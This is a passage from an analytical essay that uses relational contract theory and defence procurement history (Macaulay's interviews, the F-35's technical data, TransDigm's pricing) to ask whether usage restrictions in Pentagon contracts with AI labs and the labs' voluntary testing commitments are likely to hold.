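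Copied wording can also regain its force. *Contractual Landmines* (Scott, Choi and Gulati, 2024) describes variations in wording that go unused for years until one side uses them as leverage in a dispute. Google's "should not be used for" looks weak now, but future Google managers could cite it if they wanted to leave a contract.

### Steady erosion or bargaining power

Anthropic's two restrictions are the best test of whether restrictions wear away over time, because they applied to a working relationship for about two years. Nobody has shown that they weakened gradually during that period. The Department accepted them again in July 2025 and then tried to remove them in one confrontation. This is evidence against steady erosion of the text, even though eight of the ten changes in the table loosened restrictions. It doesn't rule out non-enforcement, which could have happened without Anthropic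 knowing.

Bargaining power accounts better for the timing. The Department agreed to tighter terms with OpenAI three days after expelling the supplier of its only classified language model. By late April, OpenAI and xAI had signed, and Google accepted weaker wording than OpenAI's. In 2018, Google's engineers were hard to replace and the company did not need the Maven contract. Nolan reports that staff now have less leverage after years of layoffs.

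The voluntary changes of 2024 and 2025 fit this explanation less well. It seems more likely that the labs changed their minds about military work, and that the Department's power then determined how much further the terms moved. The explanation could be stretched to cover these changes by saying that the labs' desire for government business weakened their position, but it would then fit almost any loosening of terms.

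If bargaining power is the main cause, restrictions should tighten when the Department has few substitutes for a model or when a scandal makes loose terms more damaging, and should loosen at renewals when several rivals are available. A lab with a clear technical lead should be able to restore limits it gave up. This explanation would be less plausible if restrictions kept weakening between renewals without a threat, a payment or a new rival, or if the Department obtained looser terms just after losing a major supplier. The reference-point theory predicts that suppliers who accept forced changes will do little more than the contract requires. Evidence that Google adjusts its filters as promptly and thoroughly as a supplier that never objected would count against this theory.

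## Relational contracts: when the future keeps a promise the text cannot

For about two years, the Department used Claude under two restrictions that Anthropic could not monitor or easily enforce in court. If the Department followed them, which no outsider can confirm, it did so for some reason other than fear of a lawsuit, perhaps because it wanted to keep buying from Anthropic. A relational contract is economists' term for an understanding that lasts because the parties value their future dealings. Their theory gives a condition for when such a contract should hold.

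### Business without lawsuits

The idea of relational contracts goes back to the early 1960s, when Stewart Macaulay, a law professor at the University of Wisconsin, asked manufacturers what they used contracts for. *Non-Contractual Relations in Business* (Macaulay, 1963) drew on interviews with 68 businessmen and lawyers from 43 companies and six law firms. Macaulay found that businesses often planned deals loosely and seldom sued. One maker of printed packaging checked a sample of its 1953 orders and found that three-quarters had no agreed terms or no binding contract.

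Legally, a buyer who cancelled an order owed the seller its lost profit. But all ten purchasing agents Macaulay asked about this expected to be able to cancel freely and pay only for major expenses such as scrapped steel, and all 17 salespeople said they often had to accept such cancellations. One purchasing agent told him that "you don't read legalistic contract clauses at each other" if you hope to do business again.

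The hope of repeat orders often kept manufacturers to their promises without lawyers. Buyers also traded gossip about bad suppliers, and some sent their suppliers report cards. Salesmen and purchasing agents had often known each other for years. But Macaulay also noticed that manufacturers had little to quarrel about, because engineers could test most products against a specification and the trade seldom involved questions of taste or judgment. Whether a decision is "high-stakes" is a question of judgment on which honest people differ.

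Bargaining power mattered too. Car makers drafted agreements that gave their parts suppliers few or no legal rights, and the suppliers signed. The Pentagon's relations with AI labs look more like that than like a deal between equals. Macaulay called his findings preliminary, and nearly all his companies had plants in one state, so the findings show how informal dealing can work but not how common it is.

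The term "relational contract" comes from Ian Macneil, another American law professor. The economist John Kay, in *Think before you tear up an unwritten contract*, traces relational contracting to a long article that Macneil published in 1974 and later turned into a book, *The New Social Contract*. The economist Robert Gibbons recalls Oliver Williamson describing relational contracts to him in 2002 as "deals that start when you sign them". OpenAI's agreement fits that description, since the parties were rewriting it three days after signing.

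### When a promise enforces itself

Baker, Gibbons and Murphy (2001), in *Relational Contracts and the Theory of the Firm*, defined relational contracts as informal agreements sustained by the value of the future relationship. Such an agreement can depend on things only the two parties can see, and they can adapt it as events unfold. But no outsider will enforce it, so it lasts only if neither party would ever gain by breaking it.

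Suppose the Department promises a lab not to use its model for some kind of surveillance, and breaking the promise would bring a one-time gain of 50. While the relationship lasts, it is worth 20 a year more to the Department than whatever it would have without the lab. Let *d* be the weight the Department puts on next year compared with this year. If *d* is 0.9, a benefit of 20 counts as 18 when it is a year away, as 16.2 when it is two years away, and so on. The whole series adds up to *d*/(1 − *d*) times 20, which is 9 × 20 = 180. The promise holds if

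gain from breaking it ≤ *d*/(1 − *d*) × yearly value of the relationship.

Since 50 is less than 180, the Department keeps its word without any court. The table changes one assumption at a time.

| What changes | Calculation | Worth of the future | Does the promise hold against a gain of 50? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 9 × 20 | 180 | Yes |
| A rival lab has a nearly equal model, so losing this lab costs only 4 a year | 9 × 4 | 36 | No |
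| Each year there is a 30% chance that the relationship ends anyway | *d* falls to 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63, which gives 1.7 × 20 | 34 | No |
| The lab detects only a quarter of breaches | 180 ÷ 4 | 45 | No |

With these figures, the promise fails if the yearly value drops below about 5.6, the chance of an ending rises above about 21%, or the detection rate falls below about 28%. Milder changes can also make it fail when they occur together. The promise would survive a yearly value of 12, a 10% chance of an ending, or a detection rate of one half alone, but all three together reduce the value of the future to about 26, which is too low to sustain it.

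Jonathan Levin's *Relational Incentive Contracts* (2003) showed that whether such a promise holds depends on the relationship's combined value to both parties, because they can shift money between them. In the rival-lab case, the Department stands to lose only 4 a year. If the original lab offers a discount of 2 a year for as long as the Department keeps its promise, the loss rises to 6 a year, the future relationship is worth 54, and the promise holds again. The lab is then paying its customer to respect a restriction the customer has already accepted. It might do so if it cares enough about the restriction or earns enough from the contract.

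Baker and colleagues added that the temptation to break a promise depends on who owns the good. In their model, a supplier makes a good and the buyer promises a bonus if the quality is high. A buyer who already owns the good can refuse the bonus and keep the good. If the supplier owns it, a buyer who refuses the bonus still has to pay something to get the good. A Department that holds a model's weights is like the buyer who owns the good. If it could keep 16 of the 20 a year without the lab's help, breaking the promise would cost it 4 a year, the same as if a rival were waiting. Ownership by the supplier has its own drawback, because the supplier will spend effort making the good attractive to others just to bargain better.

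### Rival suppliers, new officials and secret use

By May 2026, the Department had signed up several companies for its classified networks, where Claude had reportedly been the only language model. Macaulay's buyers ordered from two or more suppliers so that one default would not stop the assembly line, and the Department has the same ordinary reason to spread its business. Whatever the motive, with each new supplier the Department loses less by disappointing the others. Similarly, Gibbons and Henderson (2012), in *Relational Contracts and Organizational Capabilities*, cite a study of Vietnamese firms in the 1990s which found that suppliers were more willing to let a customer pay later when there were few similar suppliers within a kilometre, and the customer therefore had more to lose by not paying.

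A change of administration corresponds to the 30% chance that the relationship ends. The presidency changed hands in 2017, 2021 and 2025, or once every four years. If every new president dropped the old understandings, the chance of an ending would be 25% a year, above the 21% limit. But new presidents do not always drop them. The Trump administration accepted Anthropic's restrictions before turning against them, so the danger comes from new policy as much as from new presidents. It is greatest for unwritten promises. The assurance OpenAI reportedly received that the NSA would not use its services is safer if it is in the unpublished contract text than if it depends on the officials who gave it.

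Classified use makes breaches hard to detect. Anthropic could not see the Department's prompts, so it would probably have caught far fewer than a quarter of breaches. If OpenAI's monitoring caught three quarters of them, the future relationship would be worth 135, enough to sustain the promise.

That sum assumes that a lab will leave if it detects a breach. But leaving costs the lab revenue, and since February 2026 it might also bring a supply-chain label. If the breach does 15 of harm to the lab and the label would do 200, the lab stays. The Department can work this out too, so it loses nothing by breaking the promise, however good the lab's monitoring is. A lab that ended a contract over a proven breach would have a stronger legal position than Anthropic did when it refused new terms, which might reduce the risk of a label. Even so, the Department's treatment of Anthropic probably weakened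 its informal promises to every other supplier.

The gain from breaking a promise also varies from year to year. Gibbons and Henderson describe a study of foreign-owned oil assets in 161 countries between 1960 and 2006, which counted 98 nationalisations. Governments were more likely to seize the assets when oil prices were high and political institutions were weak. A war could similarly raise the gain from breaking an AI restriction. If the gain rises from 50 to 200, it exceeds the 180 that the future is worth, and a promise that held in peacetime fails when people most need it.

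Parties can agree in advance to cooperate less when the temptation to break their agreement is high. In one version of the model that Gibbons and Henderson set out, the parties cooperate fully when temptation is low and partially when it is high, and the relationship survives. The exceptions that Anthropic reportedly offered to grant by phone would have worked this way, relaxing a restriction in an emergency so that the Department had less reason to violate it.

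The parties may also misjudge how much the relationship is worth. Halac (2012) studies relational contracts in which they do not know its value. Hegseth's praise for Claude could have led Anthropic to think the Department had a great deal to lose, but his ultimatum suggested that he disagreed.

### Agreeing on what counts as a breach

The condition assumes that both sides can recognize a breach. Gibbons and Henderson distinguish the credibility problem, which is whether to believe a promise, from the clarity problem, which is whether both sides understand it the same way. Clarity may take longer to achieve, because a company can become credible overnight by staking a lot of money, but the shared history that clarity requires takes time to build.

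Their best example is a quarrel over bonuses. Credit Suisse, a Swiss bank, took control of the American investment bank First Boston. In the first two years, the whole industry did badly, and First Boston's bankers received low bonuses, as bankers did elsewhere. In the third year, the firm did better than before but worse than its competitors, and the Swiss paid bonuses that were higher than before but lower than competitors paid. The bankers were furious, and many prominent ones left. They had believed that the policy was to match what rival banks paid, while the Swiss had believed that it was to pay for performance. Nobody had noticed the difference because both policies had produced the same bonuses for two years.

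The difference between readings of OpenAI's "high-stakes" clause could stay hidden in the same way. Under both the broad reading and the existing-rules reading, software may schedule a dental appointment but may not revoke a security clearance by itself. The difference matters only when someone wants to do something in between, such as using a score to open investigations automatically. A year without complaint would therefore be weak evidence that the Department and OpenAI mean the same thing. When a dispute does arise, each may sincerely think the other has broken its word.

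Gibbons and Henderson also discuss the cord that workers on a Toyota assembly line pull when they see a problem, which can stop the whole line. The system works only if workers and supervisors agree on which problems justify pulling it and how supervisors should respond to mistaken pulls. A worker who pulls the cord to avoid work breaks that understanding, and so does a supervisor who punishes a worker for pulling it in good faith. The Anthropic executive who asked about a military operation may have seen the question as pulling the cord. Under Secretary Michael took it as interference, and they had no agreed practice for judging who was right.

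The written contract can make matters worse, because a party can break an informal understanding by enforcing the formal one to the letter, a point Baker and colleagues credit to the economist Benjamin Klein. A commander who had privately agreed to leave some kind of analysis to people rather than AI could later insist on the words "all lawful purposes", breaking the informal promise while keeping the contract. Baker and colleagues also avoid calling relational contracts "implicit", since that suggests vagueness and these agreements often need to be especially clear.

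The parties would benefit from a forum for discussing cases before they arise. OpenAI reported in March 2026 that the Department planned a working group of AI labs, cloud providers and its own policy and operational staff. The group would do more to clarify the terms if its members worked through awkward examples, such as the officer with 200 ranked targets, than if they only exchanged general views.

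### Rules and principles in the laboratory

Parties can try to solve the clarity problem with an exact rule or a general principle. Gibbons, Grieder and colleagues (2021), in *Building an Equilibrium*, compared the two with 242 students paired as buyers and sellers. In each round, the seller chose a quality and the buyer chose a price at the same time, so either could cheat. Participants knew that the game would change after five rounds but not how. Before starting, each pair had 15 minutes to chat and write an unenforced joint statement.

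After round five, the product doubled in value to the buyer, and in about a third of the later rounds the buyer had an attractive alternative elsewhere. A typical rule was to trade the best quality, 10, for a price of 70. That divided the profit equally at first, but after the value doubled it would have given the buyer 130 and the seller 30. A principle such as always dividing the profit equally still gave guidance.

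Of the 60 pairs who received no prompting, only 18 stated a principle, all of them along with a rule, and 41 stated only a rule. The two groups had earned similar amounts before the change, but afterward the pairs with a principle averaged 1,752 points and those with only a rule averaged 1,348. The difference seems to have come more from conduct than from understanding. Pairs with a principle were not significantly more likely to agree on what their statement required in a new situation, but both partners were more likely to do what they thought it required.

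This could mean that principles work, or that people who get on well also tend to write principles. To find out, Gibbons and colleagues briefly prompted another 61 pairs to think about the principles they wanted to act on. The prompt raised the share of pairs with a principle from 30% to 85%, but average earnings barely moved. Sellers provided better quality just after the change, but some buyers then paid less than the sellers expected, and the sellers retaliated. Among the prompted pairs whose sellers were ready to supply the best quality, average quality stayed at 9.4 out of 10 when the buyer's price met the seller's expectation and was 6.6 when it did not.

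Gibbons and colleagues suspect that many of the prompted principles were poor, because those pairs less often described their agreement as clearly formulated. Principles may also do little by themselves. For the Pentagon agreements, the more useful finding is that the quarrels arose over price. Both players gained from high quality, but any change in price helped one at the other's expense. A usage restriction is more like price. A general principle might help the Department and a lab agree on testing a system before anyone relies on it, which both want. I would expect less from a principle on surveillance, because the Department loses any use that the lab rules out.

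### Employees, users and rival labs

Outsiders can sometimes impose a penalty that a lab will not or cannot. Most of them can put pressure only on the lab, though, and the lab's promise to the public differs from the Department's promise to the lab. An employee who resigns from Google or a user who cancels a ChatGPT subscription makes it more expensive for the company to sign weak terms, but neither directly penalizes the Department if it later breaks strong ones.

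Google's employees got their way over Project Maven in 2018, but their letter did not stop the classified deal in 2026. Staff with clearances might detect breaches that nobody else can see, but secrecy rules stop them from telling the public. Employee letters are therefore more useful for influencing what a company signs than for revealing what its customer does afterwards.

In March 2026, users who objected to OpenAI's Pentagon deal organised a boycott of ChatGPT. The harm a boycott does to a company depends on how long it lasts. Suppose weak terms bring a company a one-time gain of 50, and a boycott costs it 20 in the first year. If half of the remaining boycotters come back each year, the losses are worth about 36, discounted at 10% a year, and the company does better to sign and wait out the boycott. If none come back, the losses are worth 200. OpenAI and the Department strengthened the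 surveillance wording early in the protest, when it was hard to tell how long the boycott would last. Since then, OpenAI's users have had no way of knowing whether the Department honours the wording, so they cannot react to a breach.

Rival labs could do more than anyone, because they determine what the Department loses when one supplier leaves. If no other lab would accept weaker terms than the departing lab would, the yearly value in the example would rise from 4 back to at least 20. Labs might refuse such terms out of self-interest. Suppose a lab can gain 40 by taking a rival's contract, but each year has a 10% chance of a dispute of its own, in which the other labs' support would save it 200. That support is worth 20 a year, or 180 over the future, so the lab should turn the contract down. But this holds only if it believes the others would do the same, and it may gain business from a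 competitor's exclusion. An open agreement to refuse the Department's terms could also break antitrust law, which often forbids competitors to boycott a customer together.

OpenAI's conduct in February mixed the two. It told the government that Anthropic should not be labelled a supply-chain risk, and it asked the Department to offer the same terms to every lab and to try to settle with Anthropic. But it also signed on the day the Department expelled Anthropic, which reduced the Department's need to settle. OpenAI may have hoped that its terms would become a minimum for the industry, but two months later Google reportedly accepted weaker ones.

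### Promises to the testing institutes

The labs' agreements with government testing bodies are close to pure relational contracts, because the state relies on the lab's promise with no payment or lawsuit to support it. At a summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, leading labs agreed to let governments test their most advanced models before release, and Britain set up an AI Safety Institute to run such tests. In August 2024, its American counterpart, part of the Commerce Department, signed memoranda with Anthropic and OpenAI giving it access to major new models before and after release.

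The British promise ran into the clarity problem early. Politico reported in April 2024 that most of the labs had not yet given the institute pre-release access. "Access" can mean anything from testing the finished product a day before release to testing a version without safeguards for a month. Practice improved later that year, when the two institutes jointly tested an upgraded Claude and OpenAI's o1 before their release.

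A lab that keeps such a promise gets free help from government experts in finding dangerous flaws and gives politicians less reason to pass a law. If those benefits are worth 5 a year, their future value is 45 at the same *d* of 0.9. The lab will therefore wait two weeks for a test if it would lose 30 by waiting, but not if a rival is about to release a better model and the loss would be 60. The promise is therefore weakest during a race, when a hurried release is also most dangerous.

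The American arrangement continued after the administration that made it left office, though under new names and new leadership. The Trump administration renamed the institute in 2025, dropping "safety". *US in talks with AI companies over voluntary standards for new models* (Stan, 2026) reports that by July 2026 the government was negotiating voluntary release standards with the labs, building on a presidential order from June. On August 3, weeks after rogue AI agents had breached companies, the White House said it had finished a voluntary framework, which *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes as a way to test models' hacking abilities.

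The White House did not disclose the document, the metrics or the date companies would start using it (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported in September that the document was still unpublished. Keeping the tests secret may be sensible, since a published test is easier to prepare for. But employees, customers and journalists who do not know what a lab has promised cannot complain that it has broken the promise.

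At the end of September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" with the White House. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, reports that its four points centre on independent audits and internal controls. "Morally binding" is a fair description, because the promise rests wholly on its signatories' concern for their future. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) welcomed the commitment as a path towards self-regulation but thought it left other questions about governing advanced AI unanswered.

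Anthropic signed within days of losing its case in the D.C. Circuit. A lab can evidently be in open conflict with one part of the government and keep cooperating with another, which suggests that its relationships with different agencies have separate futures. Those relationships may be becoming less separate. In November, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that staff at the testing centre, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, had been asked to report informally to a White House office. If test results go to that office, a lab that reveals a weakness in its model also reveals it to the administration with which it is negotiating contracts, which gives it a reason to reveal less.

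The agreements have lasted for more than two years and now involve more companies, which is better than a sceptic would have predicted in 2023. How well the labs keep them is much less clear, because the parties can quietly do less over time while an agreement remains in place. The government can also penalise labs by replacing a voluntary promise with a law, and the labs have no equivalent penalty. This helps explain why labs' promises to the government might last longer than the government's promises to labs.

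### What relational contracts predict

If this theory is right, vague restrictions will hold best where a lab is hard to replace, runs the model on its own servers, can see how the customer uses it and could afford to lose the contract. They will fail first in emergencies and after policy changes, and unwritten assurances will fail before written ones. Protest will change the contracts companies sign more than it changes what the Department does on classified networks. Labs will shorten or skip government tests when a competitor is about to release a model.

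It would count against the theory if the Department kept honouring an unwritten assurance after the officials who gave it had left, even though several other labs could do the work and nobody could detect a breach. Self-interest would also be a poor explanation for a lab delaying a release because of an unpublished test result while a rival went ahead. The theory would fail in the opposite way if the Department broke its word in an ordinary year to a lab that met all the theory's conditions, including being able to see clearly how the Department used its model and having a model the Department could not replace.

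## What long defence relationships show

The Pentagon has bought from some suppliers for decades, so its older contracts can be used to test whether the prospect of future business restrains both sides. Economists have analysed large numbers of these contracts, and auditors have followed a few closely. The disputes are mostly about price, delay and data, and seldom about how the military may use what it bought, so they are only indirect evidence about clauses like OpenAI's. They do show who gains when a contract leaves something open and how long the advantage lasts.

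### How much the contracts leave open

Economists often use a contract's pricing as a rough measure of its completeness. Under a firm-fixed-price contract, the supplier delivers a specified product for a set sum and pays any extra costs. Under a cost-plus contract, the government repays the supplier's costs and adds a fee, which lets the two sides settle details as they go.

Patrick Bajari and Steven Tadelis explained the choice between fixed-price and cost-plus contracts in *Incentives versus Transaction Costs* (2001). A fixed price gives the supplier a reason to save money, but any change to the design forces the parties to renegotiate. Cost-plus pricing makes changes easy and savings unlikely. Suppose a fixed price leads the supplier to save 10, and a design change costs 30 in haggling and delay under a fixed price but only 5 under cost-plus. The fixed price is better if the chance of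 a change is below 40%, since 40% of the extra 25 is 10. A more detailed design lowers that chance but takes time to write. Buyers should therefore use detailed fixed-price contracts for simple purchases and less detailed cost-plus contracts for complicated ones.

A usage restriction, like a rigid design, means a military customer has to go back to the supplier when its needs change. With an "any lawful use" clause, the Department doesn't have to do this, but the lab gives up its say over lawful uses.

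Crocker and Reynolds (1993), in *The Efficiency of Incomplete Contracts*, tested a similar trade-off in Air Force contracts for jet engines. A more complete contract protects each side from the other's opportunism but takes more effort to design. They used panel data on the contracts' pricing procedures to test whether features of the companies and of the purchase predicted how complete each contract was. Reynolds had already studied three such features in a doctoral thesis, Reynolds (1989): the time before the supplier had to perform, the uncertainty of the technology, and the company's reputation. Crocker and Reynolds concluded that the parties chose the degree of completeness that kept the total cost of contracting low.

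The Air Force's engine contracts also became more complete with experience. Warren and Huff (2012), in *Contracting Officer Workload and Contractual Terms*, attribute this to the Air Force learning more about its engines, which made it easier to write terms for what might happen. They contrast it with a 2004 study of oil drilling by Kenneth Corts and Jasjit Singh, in which oil companies used more cost-plus contracts with drillers they knew well, possibly because the hope of repeat business already restrained the drillers. So experience can lead to more detailed contracts or make detail less necessary. If the engine pattern held for AI, the parties would gradually replace "high-stakes decisions" with something more exact. The engine evidence covers only one buyer and one product, though, and a contract's pricing doesn't directly show how clearly it defines a forbidden use.

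How complete a contract is also depends on how much time officials have to write it. In *Contracting officer workload, incomplete contracting, and contractual terms*, Patrick Warren (2014) studied 150,000 contracts that 85 procurement offices signed over 11 years. Offices with difficult purchases tend to hire more staff, so to isolate the effect of workload he looked at staff shortages caused by retirements, which depend largely on pension rules. Overloaded offices held fewer open competitions, used firm fixed prices less often, renegotiated more and paid more.

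The earlier report version, with Huff, gives the sizes of these effects. With 10% more contracting officers, the share of contracts open to full competition rose by about 4 percentage points, from a base of about 40%. The chance that the agency later terminated a contract fell by 0.4 points, from a base of less than 1%. The total bill fell by 2 to 4%, but this figure is less certain. The estimates based on retirements are about as large as those from the simple comparison, but their margins of error include zero.

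Those 85 offices were all civilian, but Warren and Huff also examined 4.6 million contracts from 32 Defense Department offices between 2005 and 2010. They found much the same pattern, except that busier military officers used more fixed-price contracts, which the theory does not predict. Busier officers also placed more orders under existing contracts instead of writing new ones. The Pentagon's classified AI deals with OpenAI and Google likewise amended earlier agreements. Hegseth's memo gave officials 180 days to put one phrase into every AI contract, which leaves little time to consider each contract's other wording, so more amendments should follow. The Pentagon and OpenAI amended their classified deal within three days, though public criticism explains that better than officials' workload does.

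### Competition, mergers and penalties

Officials could try to make up for loose contracts by attracting more bidders. *Competition under Incomplete Contracts and the Design of Procurement Policies* (Carril, Gonzalez-Lira and Walker, 2026) shows when this backfires. American agencies must advertise contracts they expect to exceed $25,000 on a central website. The paper uses data on about 86,000 Defense Department contracts worth $10,000 to $40,000 to compare contracts just below the $25,000 line with otherwise similar ones just above it. The share of contracts advertised jumped from about 30% to 50% at the line.

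Advertising brought in roughly 60% more bids and cut prices by 6% on average. It also raised the share of contracts that ran over budget, by about 1.4 percentage points at the threshold. The rule changed the treatment of only one contract in five, so the effect on those contracts was about five times as large, or 7 points. Delays rose by a similar amount.

Almost all of the damage came from the quarter of purchases that were hardest to specify, such as medical services and facility operation. Prices also fell most for those purchases, by 9.6% compared with 4% for the simplest quarter, but in Carril and colleagues' model the overruns outweigh the savings on complex purchases. Among contracts held by the same company, the effect on overruns and delays was smaller and statistically indistinguishable from zero. This suggests that advertising increased overruns by letting companies more prone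 to them win, not by making a given company perform worse.

These were small purchases that nearly always went to the lowest bidder, and the sample excludes research and major weapons, so they differ greatly from a deal for a frontier model. Still, a similar selection effect is plausible. When the Department opens its classified networks to any lab that accepts "any lawful use", it attracts the labs that care least about restrictions or most need the business. A lab that cared more would stay out, and the Department would not notice the loss until something went wrong.

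Mergers have the opposite effect. Carril and Duggan (2020), in *The impact of industry consolidation on government procurement*, studied the defence industry from 1985 to 2001. In 1993, at a dinner the industry calls "the last supper", the Deputy Defense Secretary urged contractors to merge because budgets were falling. The five largest companies' share of contract spending rose from 21.7% in 1990 to 31.3% in 2000. Each merger changed some product markets greatly and others hardly at all, depending on what the two companies had sold, so Carril and Duggan could compare them.

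Carril and Duggan estimate that a merger of two companies with 10% of a market each would raise the share of money awarded without competition, or after a single bid, by 7 percentage points and move 5% of the money into cost-plus contracts. But they found no significant rise in what the Department of Defense paid, either across product markets or in the major weapons programmes. They attribute this to the government's power as the main, and sometimes only, buyer, which gave suppliers a reason not to harm future dealings by overcharging. That explanation fits relational contract theory well, but they inferred it from the absence of a price rise and did not measure it directly. Their data also stop in 2001, the year Lockheed Martin won the F-35 contract.

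High profits on a contract without competition do not prove that a supplier is exploiting the buyer. William Rogerson, who surveyed the early research on defence incentives in *Economic Incentives and the Defense Procurement Process* (1994), had argued in earlier work that profits on production serve as prizes for innovation. Suppose two companies would each have to spend 60 to design a new missile, and each has an even chance of winning the production contract. Neither will enter unless the winner can expect at least 120 in later profit. A buyer that paid the winner only its production costs would save 120 once but find no competitors the next time. An AI lab that accepts loose terms on a small prototype agreement may be competing for a similar prize.

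More important suppliers also seem to be penalised less for cheating. *Defense procurement fraud, penalties, and contractor influence* (Karpoff, Lee and Vendrzyk, 1999) measures abnormal returns, the changes in a company's share price that wider market movements don't explain, after press reports of fraud investigations, indictments and suspensions in military procurement. Shares in the accused companies fell significantly, but less for the 100 largest defence contractors than for others, even after allowing for company size.

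Investors apparently expected the Department to keep buying from a company it could not easily replace, which weakens the threat of losing future business that supports any relational contract. However, share prices reflect only investors' expectations, and a top contractor might differ from others in ways other than size. Anthropic's case does not fit well with the idea that importance protects a supplier. Its model was reportedly the only one of its kind on the classified networks, yet the company received a harsher penalty for refusing a contract term than many contractors have received for fraud.

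### The F-35's missing technical data

The F-35 fighter is the Pentagon's most expensive weapon. Lockheed Martin makes the aircraft and Pratt & Whitney the engine. The United States has more than 800, plans to buy about 1,700 more, and expects to spend $1.6 trillion keeping them flying until 2088. According to *F-35 Sustainment*, a June 2026 report by the Government Accountability Office, American F-35s could fly at least one of their missions 67% of the time in 2021 and 44% of the time in 2025.

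The programme did not secure enough of the technical data, such as drawings, repair instructions and software, needed to maintain an aircraft. The data belongs to the contractors, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *GAO Report*. GAO warned in 2014 that if a programme does not settle its data rights early, the data may later be unavailable or too expensive. The Department agreed to draw up a long-term strategy but had not finished it 12 years later.

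The effects extend to repairs. In 2023, officials told GAO that many projects to let military staff do more repairs never started, because the data cost too much or negotiations with suppliers dragged on. In 2025, GAO reported that maintainers could not fix some serious corrosion without the contractor's help, because they lacked the instructions. The $13.7 billion recovery plan that the programme office began that year does not solve the problem. The problem also extends beyond this aircraft. GAO's *Weapon System Sustainment* (2025) reports that weapons programmes do not always plan for the data rights they need.

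The contractor's leverage also shows in its bonuses. The programme office pays Lockheed extra fees if the fleet reaches certain targets. Officials told GAO that it is difficult to match the targets to the military services' needs, partly because the contractor "has a lot of leverage in negotiations". Between 2020 and 2023 the office paid over $114 million in fees for readiness and supply while both stagnated or got worse. In quarterly meetings, the two sides adjusted the measured rates for problems outside Lockheed's control, such as maintenance that a service had put off. For the readiness fee, the adjustments moved Lockheed into a higher payment band in 19 of 39 periods. GAO estimates that Lockheed would have earned about $60 million of the $114 million without the adjustments.

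Nobody broke the contract, and GAO found that the adjustments it reviewed appeared to rest on valid conditions listed in the text. The targets were exact numbers, which a drafting lawyer would prefer to "high-stakes" or "appropriate", but they did not help the Department much because a supplier with leverage had helped to choose them and the conditions for adjusting them. In 2024 the programme office lowered one supply target from 82% to 77%, when the actual figure was 76%. Officials said that the fee, a little over $3 million, was meant to keep the contractor engaged while they negotiated the next contract. Under that contract, bonuses start when parts shortages still keep 38% of aircraft from performing all their missions, although the office's goal is 15%.

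The programme office and Lockheed also cooperate informally. They decided that a formula in one contract overstated Lockheed's performance, so they used another and never wrote the change down. Lockheed received about $3.7 million less than it would have under the contract's formula. The practice resembles the informal dealings Macaulay found among manufacturers. GAO objected even though the change favoured the government, because federal rules require both parties to sign such a change.

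The missing data accounts for only part of the decline. The services also spent too little on spare parts for years, factories lack capacity for some components, and corrosion went unchecked. Lockheed would have some leverage even if the Department owned every drawing, because no other company is set up to support the aircraft. The missing data makes that hard to change, because a rival or a military depot cannot take over repairs without the instructions.

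### TransDigm and the "fair and reasonable" price

TransDigm Group supplies specialised spare parts for aircraft and is the only source for many of them. The chair of a 2022 hearing in the U.S. House of Representatives described its business model as buying companies with such parts and then raising the prices. An air force that already owns the aircraft has to buy the part, which makes this almost a textbook case of hold-up.

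Officials may pay only "fair and reasonable" prices, a standard as vague as the clauses in AI contracts. The Truthful Cost or Pricing Data Act requires suppliers to certify their costs, but only above a threshold, which rose from $750,000 to $2 million in 2018. Defense Daily reported that more than 95% of the company's contracts between January 2017 and June 2019 fell below the threshold. For those contracts, officials had to apply the standard without the certified cost data that would have made it more definite.

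In 2019 the Department of Defense's Inspector General examined 112 TransDigm contracts for 46 parts and calculated that $16.1 million of the $26.2 million price was excess profit. Six of the eight officials who had handled the contracts at the main buying agency had asked TransDigm for its costs, and the company refused each time, according to Federal News Network. It provided them when the auditors asked. For eight parts, the officials had declared the price fair and reasonable because it was the "best obtainable price". At least five officials said they needed the part too urgently to do anything else.

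This case is the closest the defence record comes to a controlled comparison of how a vague term is interpreted under pressure. The officials buying the part read "fair and reasonable" to mean whatever the only supplier would accept. The auditors, who had the cost figures and no deadline, read it to mean a profit of no more than 15%. The readings differed because of who needed the part and who knew what it cost. The meaning of "appropriate human oversight" could shift in the same way if an officer in a hurry settles for the oversight that is available.

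*When Compliance Is Not Enough* (Inside Government Contracts, 2019) notes that the audit confirmed both TransDigm and the officials had complied with the Act, yet the inspector general still wanted the company to return the money voluntarily. The Department was arguing, in effect, that a party can follow every rule and still abuse a gap. The AI companies made a similar argument about surveillance with purchased data, but in that case the Department insisted that lawful conduct was enough.

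TransDigm refunded the $16.1 million after a congressional hearing. The refund equalled about 1.2% of a year's defence-related sales, based on Federal News Network's figures of $3.8 billion in 2018 sales, 35% of them related to defence. In December 2021 the DoD Office of Inspector General reported at least $20.8 million of excess profit on another 105 parts, out of a total of $38.3 million (Bloomberg News, *Pentagon Seeks Refunds as Pressure Piles on Spare Parts Maker TransDigm*). The excess reached 3,850.6% in the most extreme case (Bloomberg Law, *TransDigm Faulted at Pentagon for $21 Million in Excess Profits*, 2021).

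The second audit showed that the problem extended beyond the first audit's sample, but it did not prove that TransDigm had failed to change its behaviour, as the chair of the 2022 hearing concluded. It covered contracts from January 2017 to June 2019, and the first audit appeared only in February 2019, so nearly all the prices predate the public criticism. Rogerson's prize argument helps the company only a little. Whoever designed the parts may have sold their businesses to TransDigm for more because of these profits, but nobody in government decided that the designs deserved such a reward, and the officials paying it could not see how large it was.

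### A second engine

The Air Force escaped a similar position in the 1980s. Its F-15 and F-16 fighters used the same engine, Pratt & Whitney's F100, which wore out early and could stall so badly that the pilot had to shut it down and restart it in flight. Only Pratt & Whitney could fix the engine, and the company disputed the Air Force's requirements.

The Air Force responded by paying General Electric to develop an alternative, before choosing an aircraft for it. General Electric adapted an engine from the B-1 bomber into the F110. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Thinking About an “Engine War”* describes how the Air Force split its order between the two companies in February 1984 and had them compete each year after that for the larger share. Both engines became much more reliable than the original. Aero Corner's *The Air Force Wants Someone Other Than Pratt & Whitney and GE* reports that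 the Air Force credited the competition with saving roughly $2 billion. The Air Force was assessing its own policy, however, and nobody can observe what Pratt & Whitney would have charged without a rival.

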